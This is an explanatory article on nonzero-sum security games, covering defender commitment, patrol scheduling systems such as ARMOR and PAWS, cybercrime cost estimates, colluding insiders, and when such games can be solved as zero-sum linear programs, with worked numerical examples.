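# Nonzero-Sum Security Games with Unequal Costs and Colluding Insiders

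## What is a security game?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who protects something, and an attacker, who wants to take or damage it. The defender has too few guards, patrols or inspections to cover everything at once, and the attacker can study the defence before choosing where to strike. Because the attacker can exploit a fixed routine, the defender does better to choose what to cover at random, with odds that reflect how much each place matters. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to calculate those odds. Airport police, air marshals and wildlife rangers have worked from schedules calculated in this way, and researchers have applied the same models to computer networks.

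The attacker and defender usually want different things and face different costs for acting, so the attacker's gain is a poor guide to the defender's loss. The attacker also sometimes has help from an insider. Both complications make security games harder to analyze.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

In a security game, as defined in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues), an attacker picks one target from a list, and a defender assigns a limited number of resources (guards, dogs, air marshals) to targets. A target with a resource on it is covered. Each target has four payoffs, numbers that measure how good or bad an outcome is for a player: one for each player if the attacked target is covered, and one for each if it isn't. In an example from *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010),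 an attack on a covered target is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker, while an attack on the same target uncovered is worth −20 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. The only conditions on the payoffs are that covering the attacked target must make the defender better off and the attacker worse off.

The model also assumes that nothing else about the guards' whereabouts matters. If an attacker gets through at terminal 1 of an airport, the loss is the same whether the idle patrol was at terminal 2 or terminal 3. This simplifies reality, but it lets an analyst track one probability per target rather than one for every possible arrangement of guards.

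A strategy is a player's plan. A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "stand at terminal 1", while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several pure strategies. A player facing a mixed strategy considers the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard has to protect two targets from a thief. Target 1 is a family archive, which is irreplaceable to its owner and hard to sell. Target 2 is a case of jewellery, which the owner has insured and the thief can easily sell. If the thief attacks one target while the guard is at the other, the results are as follows.

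| | Target 1 (archive) | Target 2 (jewellery) |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss | 10 | 1 |
| Attacker's gain | 2 | 8 |

A thief who runs into the guard gets nothing, and the owner loses nothing.

No pair of definite choices is stable here. If the guard always stands at the archive, the thief's best response (the strategy with the highest payoff against what the other side is doing) is to take the jewellery. The guard should then move to the jewellery, the thief should switch to the archive, and the guard should move back. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by switching alone. This game has a Nash equilibrium only in mixed strategies.

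Write $p$ for the probability that the guard stands at target 1. Target 1 is then open with probability $1-p$ and target 2 with probability $p$, so the thief expects $2(1-p)$ from the first and $8p$ from the second. If either number were larger, the thief would go there every time, the guard would follow, and the chase would start again. So the two must be equal:

$$2(1-p) = 8p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.2$$

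The thief then expects 1.6 from either target. Now write $q$ for the probability that the thief hits target 1. A guard at target 1 leaves the jewellery open, for an expected loss of $1-q$. A guard at target 2 leaves the archive open, for an expected loss of $10q$. These must be equal too, or the guard would settle in one place:

$$1-q = 10q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{11}$$

Either way the owner expects to lose $10/11$, or about 0.91.

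So the guard spends four nights in five beside the jewellery, which the owner hardly minds losing. This is because the guard's odds have to balance the thief's temptations, and so depend only on the thief's payoffs. The thief's odds likewise depend only on the owner's payoffs, since they have to balance the owner's losses. If the archive were worth 20 to the owner instead of 10, the guard's odds would not change, but the thief would go there one time in 21 instead of one in 11.

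Korzhyk and colleagues prove the general version for any number of targets, when each guard can cover any single one. Let $E$ be the attacker's expected payoff in equilibrium, and let $U_a^u(i)$ and $U_a^c(i)$ be the attacker's payoffs at target $i$ when it is uncovered and covered. Every target worth at least $E$ to the attacker when uncovered gets cover with probability

$$c_i = \frac{U_a^u(i) - E}{U_a^u(i) - U_a^c(i)}$$

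and the rest get none. For the archive that is $(2-1.6)/(2-0) = 0.2$. Among the covered targets, the attacker's probabilities are inversely proportional to how much difference cover makes to the defender, here $1/10$ against $1$, which gives $1/11$ and $10/11$. The equilibrium is also unique, provided that $E$ does not happen to equal one of the attacker's own payoffs. In the example $E$ is 1.6 and those payoffs are 0, 2 and 8, so there is no second equilibrium to worry about.

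In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The example is nonzero-sum because the two payoffs add up to −8 when the thief takes the archive, 7 when the thief takes the jewellery, and 0 when the guard is in the way. Hurting the attacker therefore doesn't always help the defender. Both sides are better off if the thief takes the unguarded jewellery rather than the unguarded archive, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game. The owner would therefore like to steer the thief toward the jewellery.

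### Announcing the odds

Nash equilibrium suits a contest in which neither side sees the other's strategy before acting. A thief who has watched the building for a month has seen the defender's strategy, and a commitment equilibrium fits that case better. In a commitment equilibrium (usually called a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg), the defender fixes a strategy first, and the attacker observes it and responds. The attacker learns the odds of each action but not which action is drawn on a given night. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) draws this distinction carefully and stresses that the commitment must be binding, because an attacker will not believe a defender who merely states a plan and would gain by dropping it.

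Suppose the owner announces the same 0.2 as before and sticks to it. The thief expects 1.6 from either target, so is indifferent between them. The owner would much rather the thief attacked the jewellery, for an expected loss of $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, than the archive, for an expected loss of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so the thief goes for the jewellery. The expected loss falls from 0.91 to 0.20, although the guard behaves exactly as before.

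The saving comes entirely from the thief's behaviour. In Nash equilibrium the thief has to try the archive one time in eleven, because otherwise the guard would do better to always guard the jewellery. Those visits account for about 0.73 of the 0.91. Once the owner has given up the freedom to move the guard, the thief no longer needs to visit the archive.

The tie-breaking rule may look like cheating. Why would a thief do the owner a favour? The answer is that the owner can buy the favour for almost nothing, by shifting the odds a little:

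| Announced probability of guarding target 1 | Attacker expects from target 1 | Attacker expects from target 2 | Attacker hits | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.62 | 1.52 | Target 1 | 8.10 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 | Either | 8.00 or 0.20 |
| 0.21 | 1.58 | 1.68 | Target 2 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.00 | Target 2 | 0.50 |

At 0.21 the thief strictly prefers the jewellery and the owner loses 0.21. At 0.201 the owner loses 0.201, and the loss keeps falling towards 0.2 as the probability does. The convention lets the analyst use 0.2 itself. If the attacker instead broke ties against the defender, the owner would want the smallest probability above 0.2, and there isn't one. An equilibrium with favourable tie-breaking always exists, which Sinha, Fang and colleagues give in *Stackelberg Security Games* as a reason the field prefers the convention. It is still standard in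 recent work such as *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) and *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026).

The top row of the table is more worrying than the tie. The best announcement is right at the point where the owner's expected loss jumps, and the owner can only find that point by knowing the thief's payoffs. If the archive is worth 2.2 to the thief instead of 2, an announced 0.21 is too low, and the expected loss is 7.9. A sensible owner would probably announce something like 0.25, which keeps the expected loss at 0.25 until the archive is worth about 2.67 to the thief.

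Announcing doesn't always help this much. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum games, the player does no better by committing. If the thief valued the two targets at 10 and 1, as the owner does, the guard would stand at the archive ten nights in eleven, and the owner would expect to lose 0.91 with or without an announcement.

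### From the airport to the forest

The first site was Los Angeles International Airport, where police have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007 to place checkpoints on the inbound roads and to route bomb-sniffing dogs around eight terminals. Before that, Jain and colleagues report, the police rotated the checkpoints with some random changes, but the schedule still had a pattern because no checkpoint stayed in the same place two days in a row. ARMOR draws each schedule from the commitment equilibrium of a game whose payoffs come from security experts. It also allows for several types of attacker, such as a 20 per cent chance of a well-financed group and an 80 per cent chance of an amateur. A sister program, IRIS, went into limited use with the US Federal Air Marshal Service in October 2009. Its scheduling problem is much harder because each marshal has to fly a tour that ends where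 it began, and a single week of test data included 2,571 flights.

Nobody really knows whether ARMOR stopped any attacks. In simulations with the airport's own payoffs, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six placed uniformly at random (average payoffs of 1.11 and −1.47). But those simulations assume an attacker who behaves as the model predicts, so they test the model's calculations more than its assumptions about attackers. The checkpoints found 30 drug offences in 2008, against 4 in the fifteen months before ARMOR, but the number of checkpoints also changed, and Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison. They never ran a long trial that switched between old and new schedules, partly because attackers would have reacted to the switching.

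The US Coast Guard followed with PROTECT, which schedules port patrols. Milind Tambe, whose group at the University of Southern California worked on these systems, said in Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) that all of them were still in use and that PROTECT was running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston.

The next application was wildlife protection. *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for planning foot patrols against poachers, which its developers first tried in Uganda in 2014 and then put into regular use in Malaysia. Unlike the airport model, it treats the game as zero-sum and assumes that poachers choose imperfectly, favouring the better targets without always picking the best. In the first trials, one patrol route ran straight across a lake. Later patrols recorded 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre,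 compared with 0.57 on an earlier tiger survey, but that survey had a different purpose and so is a weak baseline. By late 2020, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020), the developers were about to add PAWS to SMART, a data tool for conservation managers.

### Two harder opponents

Governments and large companies worry less about someone like a poacher, who sets a snare and hopes, than about an opponent more like the stealthy attacker that the computer-security literature calls an advanced persistent threat, or simply an advanced attacker. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with great expertise and resources who combines cyber, physical and deceptive methods, pursues the same objectives over a long period, and adapts to the defender's resistance. Such an attacker often aims to get a foothold in an organisation's systems and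 keep extracting information. The two-target game doesn't fit this behaviour well, because its thief strikes once and everybody knows the result. Sinha and colleagues note that attacks on computer systems can go unnoticed for days or months, so the defender may not know who currently controls the target.

The insider is the third player. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, counts as an insider anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, which includes former employees. Insiders do harm for money, on their own account or by accident, and the agency uses the term "collusive threats" for those who work with an outside attacker. A randomised defence depends on the thief not knowing where the guard will be. If an insider tells the thief each evening where the guard will stand, the thief can hit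 the unguarded target every time. With the guard still on the 0.2 odds, the thief's expected gain doubles from 1.6 to 3.2, and the owner's expected loss rises from 0.20 to 8.20.

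## Why do the two sides' payoffs rarely sum to zero?

The archive game was nonzero-sum only because the owner and the thief valued the same two things differently. Most real contests are nonzero-sum for several reasons at once. One example is the theft of copper cable from a railway. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) notes that the repair can cost tens of thousands when the thief gets very little for the metal.

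Suppose that the railway either patrols a stretch of line on a given night or doesn't, and that a patrol always catches a thief before the thief cuts any cable. Let $V_A$ be what the cable is worth to the thief as scrap, $V_D$ what the railway pays to replace it, and $D$ the cost of the delays. Each side also has a move cost, the price of one theft ($C_A$) or one patrol ($C_D$), and a thief who meets a patrol suffers a punishment worth $F$. On an unpatrolled night a theft gives

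$$\text{thief: } V_A - C_A \qquad \text{railway: } -V_D - D \qquad \text{total: } (V_A - V_D) - D - C_A$$

and on a patrolled night an attempted theft gives

$$\text{thief: } -C_A - F \qquad \text{railway: } -C_D \qquad \text{total: } -C_A - C_D - F$$

Barring a coincidence, both totals are zero only if the two sides value the cable equally and every other parameter is zero. With $V_A=5$, $V_D=8$, $D=20$, $C_A=1$, $C_D=2$ and $F=10$, the four possible nights have the following payoffs.

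| | Railway | Thief | Total | Where the total comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patrol, no theft | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing happens |
| No patrol, theft | −28 | 4 | −24 | Thief's own cost (1), different valuations (3), destroyed value (20) |
| Patrol, no theft | −2 | 0 | −2 | Railway's own cost (2) |
| Patrol, attempted theft | −2 | −11 | −13 | Both sides' own costs (3), punishment (10) |

The two sides' total payoff changes from row to row, and this variation matters. If the total were −5 in every row, an analyst could add 5 to one side's payoffs and get a zero-sum game without changing anyone's decisions.

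### Where the money goes

The simplest cause is that each side pays its own costs and the other side doesn't collect them. The railway gains nothing from the thief's petrol. Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara (2012), in *Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs*, build a whole model around this. A sender moves supplies over a network of roads, and an attacker chooses which roads to hit. Let $f$ list the traffic on each road, $p$ the probability of each attack, $c$ the cost of each attack, and $M$ the harm that each attack does per unit of traffic on each road. The payoffs are

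$$\text{sender: } -pMf \qquad \text{attacker: } pMf - pc$$

When the two payoffs are added, the harm cancels, leaving $-pc$, where $pc$ is the attacker's average spending on attacks. In their example there are two roads. An attack on the top road does 102 of harm if all the traffic is there, and an attack on the bottom road does 3 if all the traffic is there. When attacks are free, the game is zero-sum and the sender puts only 3/105 of the traffic on the top road. When an attack on the top road costs 100, the sender puts 103/105 of the traffic there. The attacker still hits the top road 3 times in 105, because those odds, like the thief's in the archive game, depend only on the other side's payoffs. The sender expects to lose 2.91 in both versions, but the attacker's expected payoff falls from 2.91 to 0.06. The difference of 2.86 (allowing for rounding) is the attacker's average spending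 on attacks, none of which goes to the sender.

When the two sides value an asset differently, their payoffs can sum to more or less than zero. Anderson and colleagues cite a study for the Dutch government which found that consumers who downloaded pirated entertainment gained two dollars' worth of value for each dollar the music industry lost, so the total was positive. Other attackers have no use for the asset. Doyle and Moschetta (2026), in *Tracking the unseen*, quote the FBI on the Com, a loose community of more than a thousand mostly young hackers whose motives include retaliation, ideology and notoriety as well as money. They also describe a cyber-attack on a Norwegian dam that released large volumes of water for several hours, though the water was presumably of no use to the attackers. Norway blamed a hostile state or its sympathisers, and read the attack as a show of what they could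 do.

The largest number in the table is the 20 for delays, which the railway loses and nobody gains. Robbery is an extreme example of value being destroyed in this way. In UK Home Office figures from 2005, quoted by Anderson and colleagues, the robber took £109, while the robbery also cost £483 in health services, £1,011 in lost output and £3,048 in distress. That's about £42 of extra harm for every pound the robber gained. Most of that harm is distress, which is hard to put a price on, but the ratio is still about 14 to 1 without it.

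Punishment makes the attacker worse off without giving the defender anything. If the thief paid a fine to the railway instead, the thief's loss would equal the railway's gain and the two would cancel. In practice, punishment also costs the defender's side money. According to the same Home Office figures, the criminal justice system spent £2,601 on a typical robbery and £1,137 on a typical burglary, although the burglar took more (£846) than the robber.

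With costs and punishments in the game, both sides may prefer that no attack happens. Suppose the railway patrols with probability $p$ and sticks to it. A theft is then worth

$$4(1-p) - 11p = 4 - 15p$$

to the thief, which is negative once $p$ is above 4/15, or about 0.27. At 0.3 the thief would expect to lose 0.5 by stealing, and the railway would expect to lose 20.2. If the thief stays at home, the thief gets 0 and the railway pays 0.6 for patrols. This is deterrence, and it can't happen in a zero-sum game. A high enough attack cost can do the same without any punishment. In the two-road example, if an attack on the top road costs more than 102, the sender can put all the traffic there and the attacker can do no better than leave it alone.

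The last cause is a third player. Suppose a signaller on the railway's staff offers to tell the thief which nights have no patrol. The thief, who would have stayed at home, now steals on the 70 per cent of nights that are safe and expects to make $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$, some of which goes to the signaller. This side payment does not change the total, since the signaller receives exactly what the thief pays. But the tip-off does, because it changes which outcomes in the table occur. The railway's expected loss rises from 0.6 to 20.2, while the thief and the signaller together gain 2.8.

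Chen, Chen and Hong (2022), in *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats*, write out a version of this for an advanced attacker who is trying to take over an organisation's data. Let $x$ be the share of the organisation's resources that the attacker controls, and $\gamma$ the amount of information the insider sells, from 0 to 1. At any moment the insider's profit is

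$$p_I(1-x)^2 + \gamma^2(1-x)^2 - \left(q_I\gamma + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\right)$$

where $p_I$ and $q_I$ are constants. The first term is what the insider gains from resources that are still secure, the second is the attacker's payment, and the third is the risk of detection. The payment also appears as a cost in the attacker's formula, so it cancels in the total. The risk term appears in nobody else's formula, much like $F$ on the railway. What the attacker gets for the money is a lower chance of detection, which shrinks by a factor of $(1-\gamma)^2$.

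The insider gains both when the defender keeps more of the data and when the attacker pays. Chen and colleagues conclude that this mix of competition and cooperation rules out the usual zero-sum methods. Even a three-player game whose payoffs summed to zero wouldn't be a pure conflict, because two players could still gain together at the third's expense.

### How large the gaps are

In February 2011 the defence contractor Detica estimated, in a report for the UK Cabinet Office, that cybercrime cost Britain £27bn a year, including £21bn to companies. Few people believed the figure. The chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence then asked Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and several co-authors to set out what was known. Their study is the most careful attempt to measure the gaps between the two sides' payoffs. It divided the money into criminal revenue (the criminals' gross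 receipts), direct losses to victims, indirect losses such as the savings banks miss when people don't trust online banking, and defence costs. If cybercrime were zero-sum, criminal revenue would equal direct losses, and indirect losses and defence costs would be zero.

Anderson and colleagues' best-known example is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7m, while the world probably spent more than $1bn on preventing spam. Even a third of $1bn, to match the botnet's share of the spam, is more than 120 times what the owners earned. But the owners were only the advertisers. Anderson and colleagues put the sales of unlicensed online pharmacies, which most spam promoted, at up to $288m a year, and most of the customers seem to have received their pills.

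The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of crime:

| Type of crime | Taken per citizen per year | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Defence and enforcement cost much less than the amount stolen |
| Payment-card fraud | A few tens of dollars | Defence roughly equals the losses; lost business is several times higher |
| New computer crimes, such as fake antivirus software | A couple of dollars | Defence and indirect costs are at least ten times the takings |

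These figures are rough. Where Anderson and colleagues had a number for only Britain or only the world, they usually estimated the other from Britain's 5 per cent share of world GDP. One of the largest items, $10bn a year for users to clean up infected computers, relies on a consumer survey whose reliability they call highly questionable. They put card fraud at a few pounds per citizen in the abstract but a few tens of pounds in the conclusion. They say they are reasonably sure only of the orders of magnitude, and they refuse to total their table because somebody might quote the result.

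Comparing defence spending to losses is also a problem because the losses are low partly due to the defences. Without spam filters, the botnet would presumably have earned more than $2.7m. So the ratio can't show how much of the spending is wasted. Anderson and colleagues think a lot of it is, and recommend spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. They estimated that the world spent $400m a year on law enforcement against cybercrime and $3.4bn on antivirus software. Whether or not they're right, defenders spend money that attackers don't receive, which is enough to make the game nonzero-sum.

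*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 repeat of the exercise by Anderson and a slightly different team, reports much the same pattern. New computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defence against botnets and similar platforms costs tens of dollars. One of the team, Clayton (2019), says in the talk *Plus Ça Change* that ransomware, a new crime that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, brought criminals $16m in 2015–17, and that the actual losses were "several orders of magnitude higher". Two orders of magnitude would be $1.6bn, which is consistent with his estimate of perhaps $1bn to $2bn in damage from just two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. He also warns about the data; the chipmaker TSMC, for example, first reported a loss of $255m and later cut it to $84m.

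*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives the newest estimate, meant as a baseline for judging how much AI adds to cybercrime. It reviews 27 estimates and puts the total at about $500bn a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100bn to $1tn. Individuals lose about $200bn directly, businesses and public bodies lose another $200bn, including about $125bn in recovery costs, and prevention accounts for the remaining $100bn. On these figures, roughly $275bn a year passes from victims to criminals and $225bn goes on recovery and prevention. This gap is much smaller than the tenfold one for new computer crimes, probably because ordinary fraud makes up so much of the total. But the estimate leaves out interrupted business and lost trust, so the true gap is probably wider.

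The data behind these estimates are thin. For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues start from a UK government survey in which 43 per cent of firms reported a breach or attack, 16 per cent of those suffered some harm, and the worst incident cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average. They multiply by three to allow for other incidents, which they call a subjective judgement, and then scale up to the world by GDP. For individuals, they use a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans. Bank and card fraud affected about 1 per cent of respondents but accounted for $38 of the $49 average loss, so most of a $200bn estimate rests on the answers of a hundred or so people. The survey covered six crimes, which the calculation assumes make up 30 per cent of all cybercrime against individuals. If the share were 14 per cent, as Lukosiute and colleagues give for 2024, the estimate would rise to about $440bn.

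Online scams come closest to zero-sum. As Lukosiute and colleagues point out, the scammers' revenue should in principle equal the victims' losses, less the cost of laundering the money. But UN estimates suggest that gangs may be forcing some 220,000 people in Myanmar and Cambodia to carry out such scams, and neither side's payoffs include their suffering.

### Why assume zero-sum anyway?

Part of the answer is convenience. Okamoto and colleagues note that finding equilibria is generally harder in nonzero-sum games, and that such games may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so a defender may not know which one to prepare for. (Some nonzero-sum games, including theirs, have the same Nash equilibria as a related zero-sum game, and the next section explains when this works.)

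The better reason is caution. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can assume that the attacker wants whatever hurts most, and choose the strategy $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \min_a U_D(x, a)$$

where $U_D$ is the defender's expected payoff and $a$ is the attacker's action. The attacker's payoffs don't appear anywhere in this formula. Whatever the attacker turns out to want, the defender does at least this well, as long as the defender's own payoffs are right.

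In the archive game, the cautious policy is to guard the archive ten nights in eleven, and the owner then expects to lose 0.91 whichever target the thief prefers. If the owner instead announces a 0.25 chance of guarding the archive, the expected loss falls to 0.25 if the thief wants the jewellery but rises to 7.5 if the thief wants the archive, perhaps out of spite. The two policies have equal expected losses when the chance of a spiteful thief is one in eleven. Above that, the cautious policy is better, and an owner with a few bitter relatives might well choose it.

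The zero-sum assumption may also be roughly true for some attackers. Anderson and colleagues observe that terrorists try to be as annoying as possible, while most online criminals try to stay invisible. Doyle and Moschetta think cybercriminals have become more willing to do damage and increasingly try to halt manufacturing, healthcare or food supply. But a gang that shuts down a factory for ransom wants the harm mainly as a threat. The gang would prefer a ransom payment to a ruined factory, and the owner might too, so they can still bargain.

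A cautious defender overspends when deterrence would have worked. On the railway, the cautious choice is to patrol every night, at a cost of 2, because the formula treats the thief as someone who will steal whenever stealing hurts the railway. But this thief also dislikes being caught, so patrolling three nights in ten is enough to prevent the theft, at an average cost of 0.6. Ignoring that dislike more than triples the railway's costs.

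A zero-sum model is also cautious only if it starts from the defender's losses. An analyst who starts from the attacker's gains, which are sometimes easier to observe, would put the railway's loss from a cable theft at 4 rather than 28. The same analyst would record an arrest as a gain of 11 for the railway because the thief loses 11, which implausibly implies that the railway is better off when a thief is caught than when no one tries to steal.

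An insider's tip-off doubles even the cautious owner's expected loss, from 0.91 to 1.82. That is still much lower than the 8.20 an owner using the 0.2 odds would expect to lose to an informed thief, but the cautious strategy is no longer the best one. If the thief always knows where the guard is, the owner should guard the archive every night and accept the loss of the jewellery, which is 1.

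## When can a nonzero-sum security game be solved as a zero-sum one?

Players in a nonzero-sum game can act exactly as they would in a zero-sum one when separable costs are the only reason their payoffs don't sum to zero. A cost is separable if it depends only on what the player paying it does. For example, a saboteur's spending on explosives and a defender's spending on patrols are separable if neither changes with what the other player does.

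Let $x$ be the defender's action, $y$ the attacker's action, and $L(x,y)$ the harm, which the attacker values exactly as much as the defender minds it. Each side also pays for its own action:

$$\text{defender: } -L(x,y) - c_D(x) \qquad \text{attacker: } L(x,y) - c_A(y)$$

The total is $-c_D(x) - c_A(y)$, which varies with what the players do, so the game is nonzero-sum. Now imagine that a third party pays the defender a bonus equal to whatever the attacker spends, and pays the attacker a bonus equal to whatever the defender spends:

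$$\text{defender: } -L(x,y) - c_D(x) + c_A(y) \qquad \text{attacker: } L(x,y) - c_A(y) + c_D(x)$$

These payoffs sum to zero, and the bonuses don't change either player's best responses. A defender who compares two actions $x$ and $x'$ against the same attack $y$ gets the bonus $c_A(y)$ either way, so it cancels. The attacker's bonus cancels in the same way. If the opponent plays a mixed strategy, the bonus becomes an average, which the player who receives it still can't affect. The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibria.

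In this numerical example, a saboteur replaces the railway's cable thief, and there is no punishment. The damage is 28, and the saboteur also values it at 28. An attack costs 1 and a patrol costs 2.

| | Original payoffs (railway, saboteur) | With the bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| No patrol, no attack | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| No patrol, attack | −28, 27 | −27, 27 |
| Patrol, no attack | −2, 0 | −2, 2 |
| Patrol, attempted attack | −2, −1 | −1, 1 |

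In both versions the railway patrols with probability 27/28 and the saboteur attacks with probability 1/14.

### What the zero-sum version is good for

In a two-player zero-sum game, the cautious strategy, with the best guaranteed payoff, is also an equilibrium strategy, so each side can find its own without guessing what the other will do. This is minimax reasoning. For the railway, with patrol probability $p$ and the bonuses included, that means finding the largest $v$ for which

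$$v \le -2p, \qquad v \le -27(1-p) - p, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1$$

There is one inequality for each action the saboteur might take. The solution is $p = 27/28$ and $v \approx -1.93$. A problem with a linear goal and linear constraints is called a linear program, and computers can solve very large ones quickly. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the pairs of minimax strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are exactly the Nash equilibria, all of them give the same payoffs, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game). For two-player games in general, finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, which most computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast general method exists.

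The equilibria are also interchangeable. If one equilibrium pairs patrol plan 1 with attack plan 1, and another pairs patrol plan 2 with attack plan 2, then patrol plan 1 and attack plan 2 also form an equilibrium. A defender can therefore play any equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the attacker has chosen.

### What the zero-sum version gets wrong

The payoffs in the zero-sum version are wrong because the bonuses are imaginary. The railway's actual expected loss is 2, not 1.93, and the saboteur's expected payoff is 0. The real payoffs can also differ between equilibria. Okamoto and colleagues give an example with a single road, on which the attacker can do 5 of harm at a cost of 3 or 3 of harm at a cost of 1. Either attack nets the attacker 2, and the sender has no other road, so both attacks are equilibria. They have the same value in the zero-sum version, but the sender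 loses 5 in one and 3 in the other.

It is also easy to apply minimax reasoning to the wrong payoffs. On its real payoffs, the railway's safest plan is still to patrol every night, but this is not its equilibrium strategy. The mismatch is worse in *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* (Dahan and Amin, 2015), where an operator sends goods through a network and an attacker cuts links. The operator pays for transport even if the goods never arrive, so its only perfectly safe plan is to send nothing. But in equilibrium, it sends some goods as long as they are worth more than they cost to transport.

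The most important thing the zero-sum version loses is the value of commitment, which is zero in any zero-sum game. In the real game, the railway can announce a patrol probability just above 27/28, which keeps the saboteur at home and cuts the railway's expected loss from 2 to about 1.93. In Okamoto and colleagues' two-road network, where attacks are costlier, commitment cuts the sender's expected loss from 2.91 to about 0.06. The two versions differ because the defender receives the bonus $c_A(y)$ only in the zero-sum one. The bonus is irrelevant to a defender who takes the attack as given, but a defender who commits can change the attack, and the bonus would make that defender less keen to deter expensive attacks. The zero-sum version is therefore safe to use when both sides move without seeing each other's plans, but misleading when the attacker has watched the defender first.

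### Attacks on a transport network

Okamoto and colleagues proved the equivalence for their network game, in which only the attacker pays costs. The sender, who chooses the traffic $f$, gets $-pMf$, and the attacker, who chooses the attack probabilities $p$, gets $pMf - pc$. Their lemma is that $f$ is a best response to $p$ exactly when it minimises the attacker's payoff. As in the bonus argument, the sender can't affect $pc$, so the same traffic choices minimise both $pMf$ and $pMf - pc$.

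Their Theorem 1 says that $(f,p)$ is a Nash equilibrium if and only if $f$ minimises the attacker's maximum payoff and $p$ maximises the attacker's minimum payoff. One direction follows quickly from the lemma. For the other, suppose that $(f,p)$ is an equilibrium but some other traffic plan $f'$ has a lower maximum. Since $p$ is a best response to $f$, the maximum against $f$ is $pMf - pc$. Against $f'$ the attacker gets less than that from every strategy, including $p$ itself, so

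$$pMf' - pc < pMf - pc$$

and therefore $pMf' < pMf$. The sender would then do better by switching to $f'$, so $(f,p)$ wasn't an equilibrium after all. Once $f$ is settled, a similar argument settles $p$.

The theorem turns the sender's problem into a linear program. Write $M_a f - c_a$ for the net reward of attack $a$, which is the harm it does minus its cost. If the attacker can make only one attack, the sender chooses the traffic that makes the largest net reward as small as possible. If the attacker can make up to $k$ attacks at once, the sender has to hold down the sum of the $k$ largest:

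$$\text{minimise } kR + \sum_a \lambda_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad R + \lambda_a \ge M_a f - c_a \ \text{ for every attack } a$$

with $R$, $\lambda_a$ and $f$ all at least zero, and with $f$ carrying all the supplies to their destination. Here $R$ works as a common threshold, and $\lambda_a$ is the amount by which attack $a$ exceeds it. If the net rewards are 10, 8, 7 and 7 and $k$ is 2, then $R = 8$ and a single $\lambda$ of 2 give $16 + 2 = 18$, which is the sum of the two largest. The program never has to list combinations of attacks. With 100 possible attacks and 300 roads it has 401 variables, although an attacker who can make up to five attacks at once has about 79 million combinations to choose from.

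The attacker's strategy comes from the dual program, a companion problem that every linear program has. Each road's length is the expected harm of using it, and the sender takes the shortest route. The attacker picks the probabilities that make the shortest routes as long as possible, net of attack costs. Okamoto and colleagues also handle a sender who isn't sure what the attacker can do, by minimising the same total averaged over the possible attackers. In the two-road network, a sender who underestimates the attacker, preparing for one attack but facing two, has an expected loss of about 100 instead of 3.

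The linear program stays small because the harm from separate attacks adds up. A convoy that meets two ambushes suffers twice, so only the probability of each attack matters. In an oil pipeline, a second cut on the same route does no extra damage, so the attacker has to plan which cuts to make together, and 20 pipes already allow more than a million sets of cuts. Strategic equivalence still gives a linear program, but it is too large to write out for any serious network. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, avoid writing it out by working in two steps. They first find how often the attacker cuts each pipe by solving a minimum-cost circulation problem, a standard problem in network optimization. Then they prove that some random plan of joint cuts always matches those frequencies while hitting every route often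 enough, and they give a polynomial-time method for constructing one.

### A test for any two-player game

The two sides don't have to value the harm equally, as long as the attacker's gain is a fixed multiple of the defender's loss. If the attacker gains $\theta$ for each unit of harm, the attacker's payoff is $\theta L(x,y) - c_A(y)$. Dividing it by $\theta$ only changes the units, and leaves

$$L(x,y) - \frac{c_A(y)}{\theta}$$

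to which the bonus argument applies as before. An attacker who gets half as much out of the harm as the defender loses therefore behaves like one who gets all of it and pays double for each attack. Dahan and Amin (2016), in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, use this step for an operator and an attacker who put different prices on a unit of goods.

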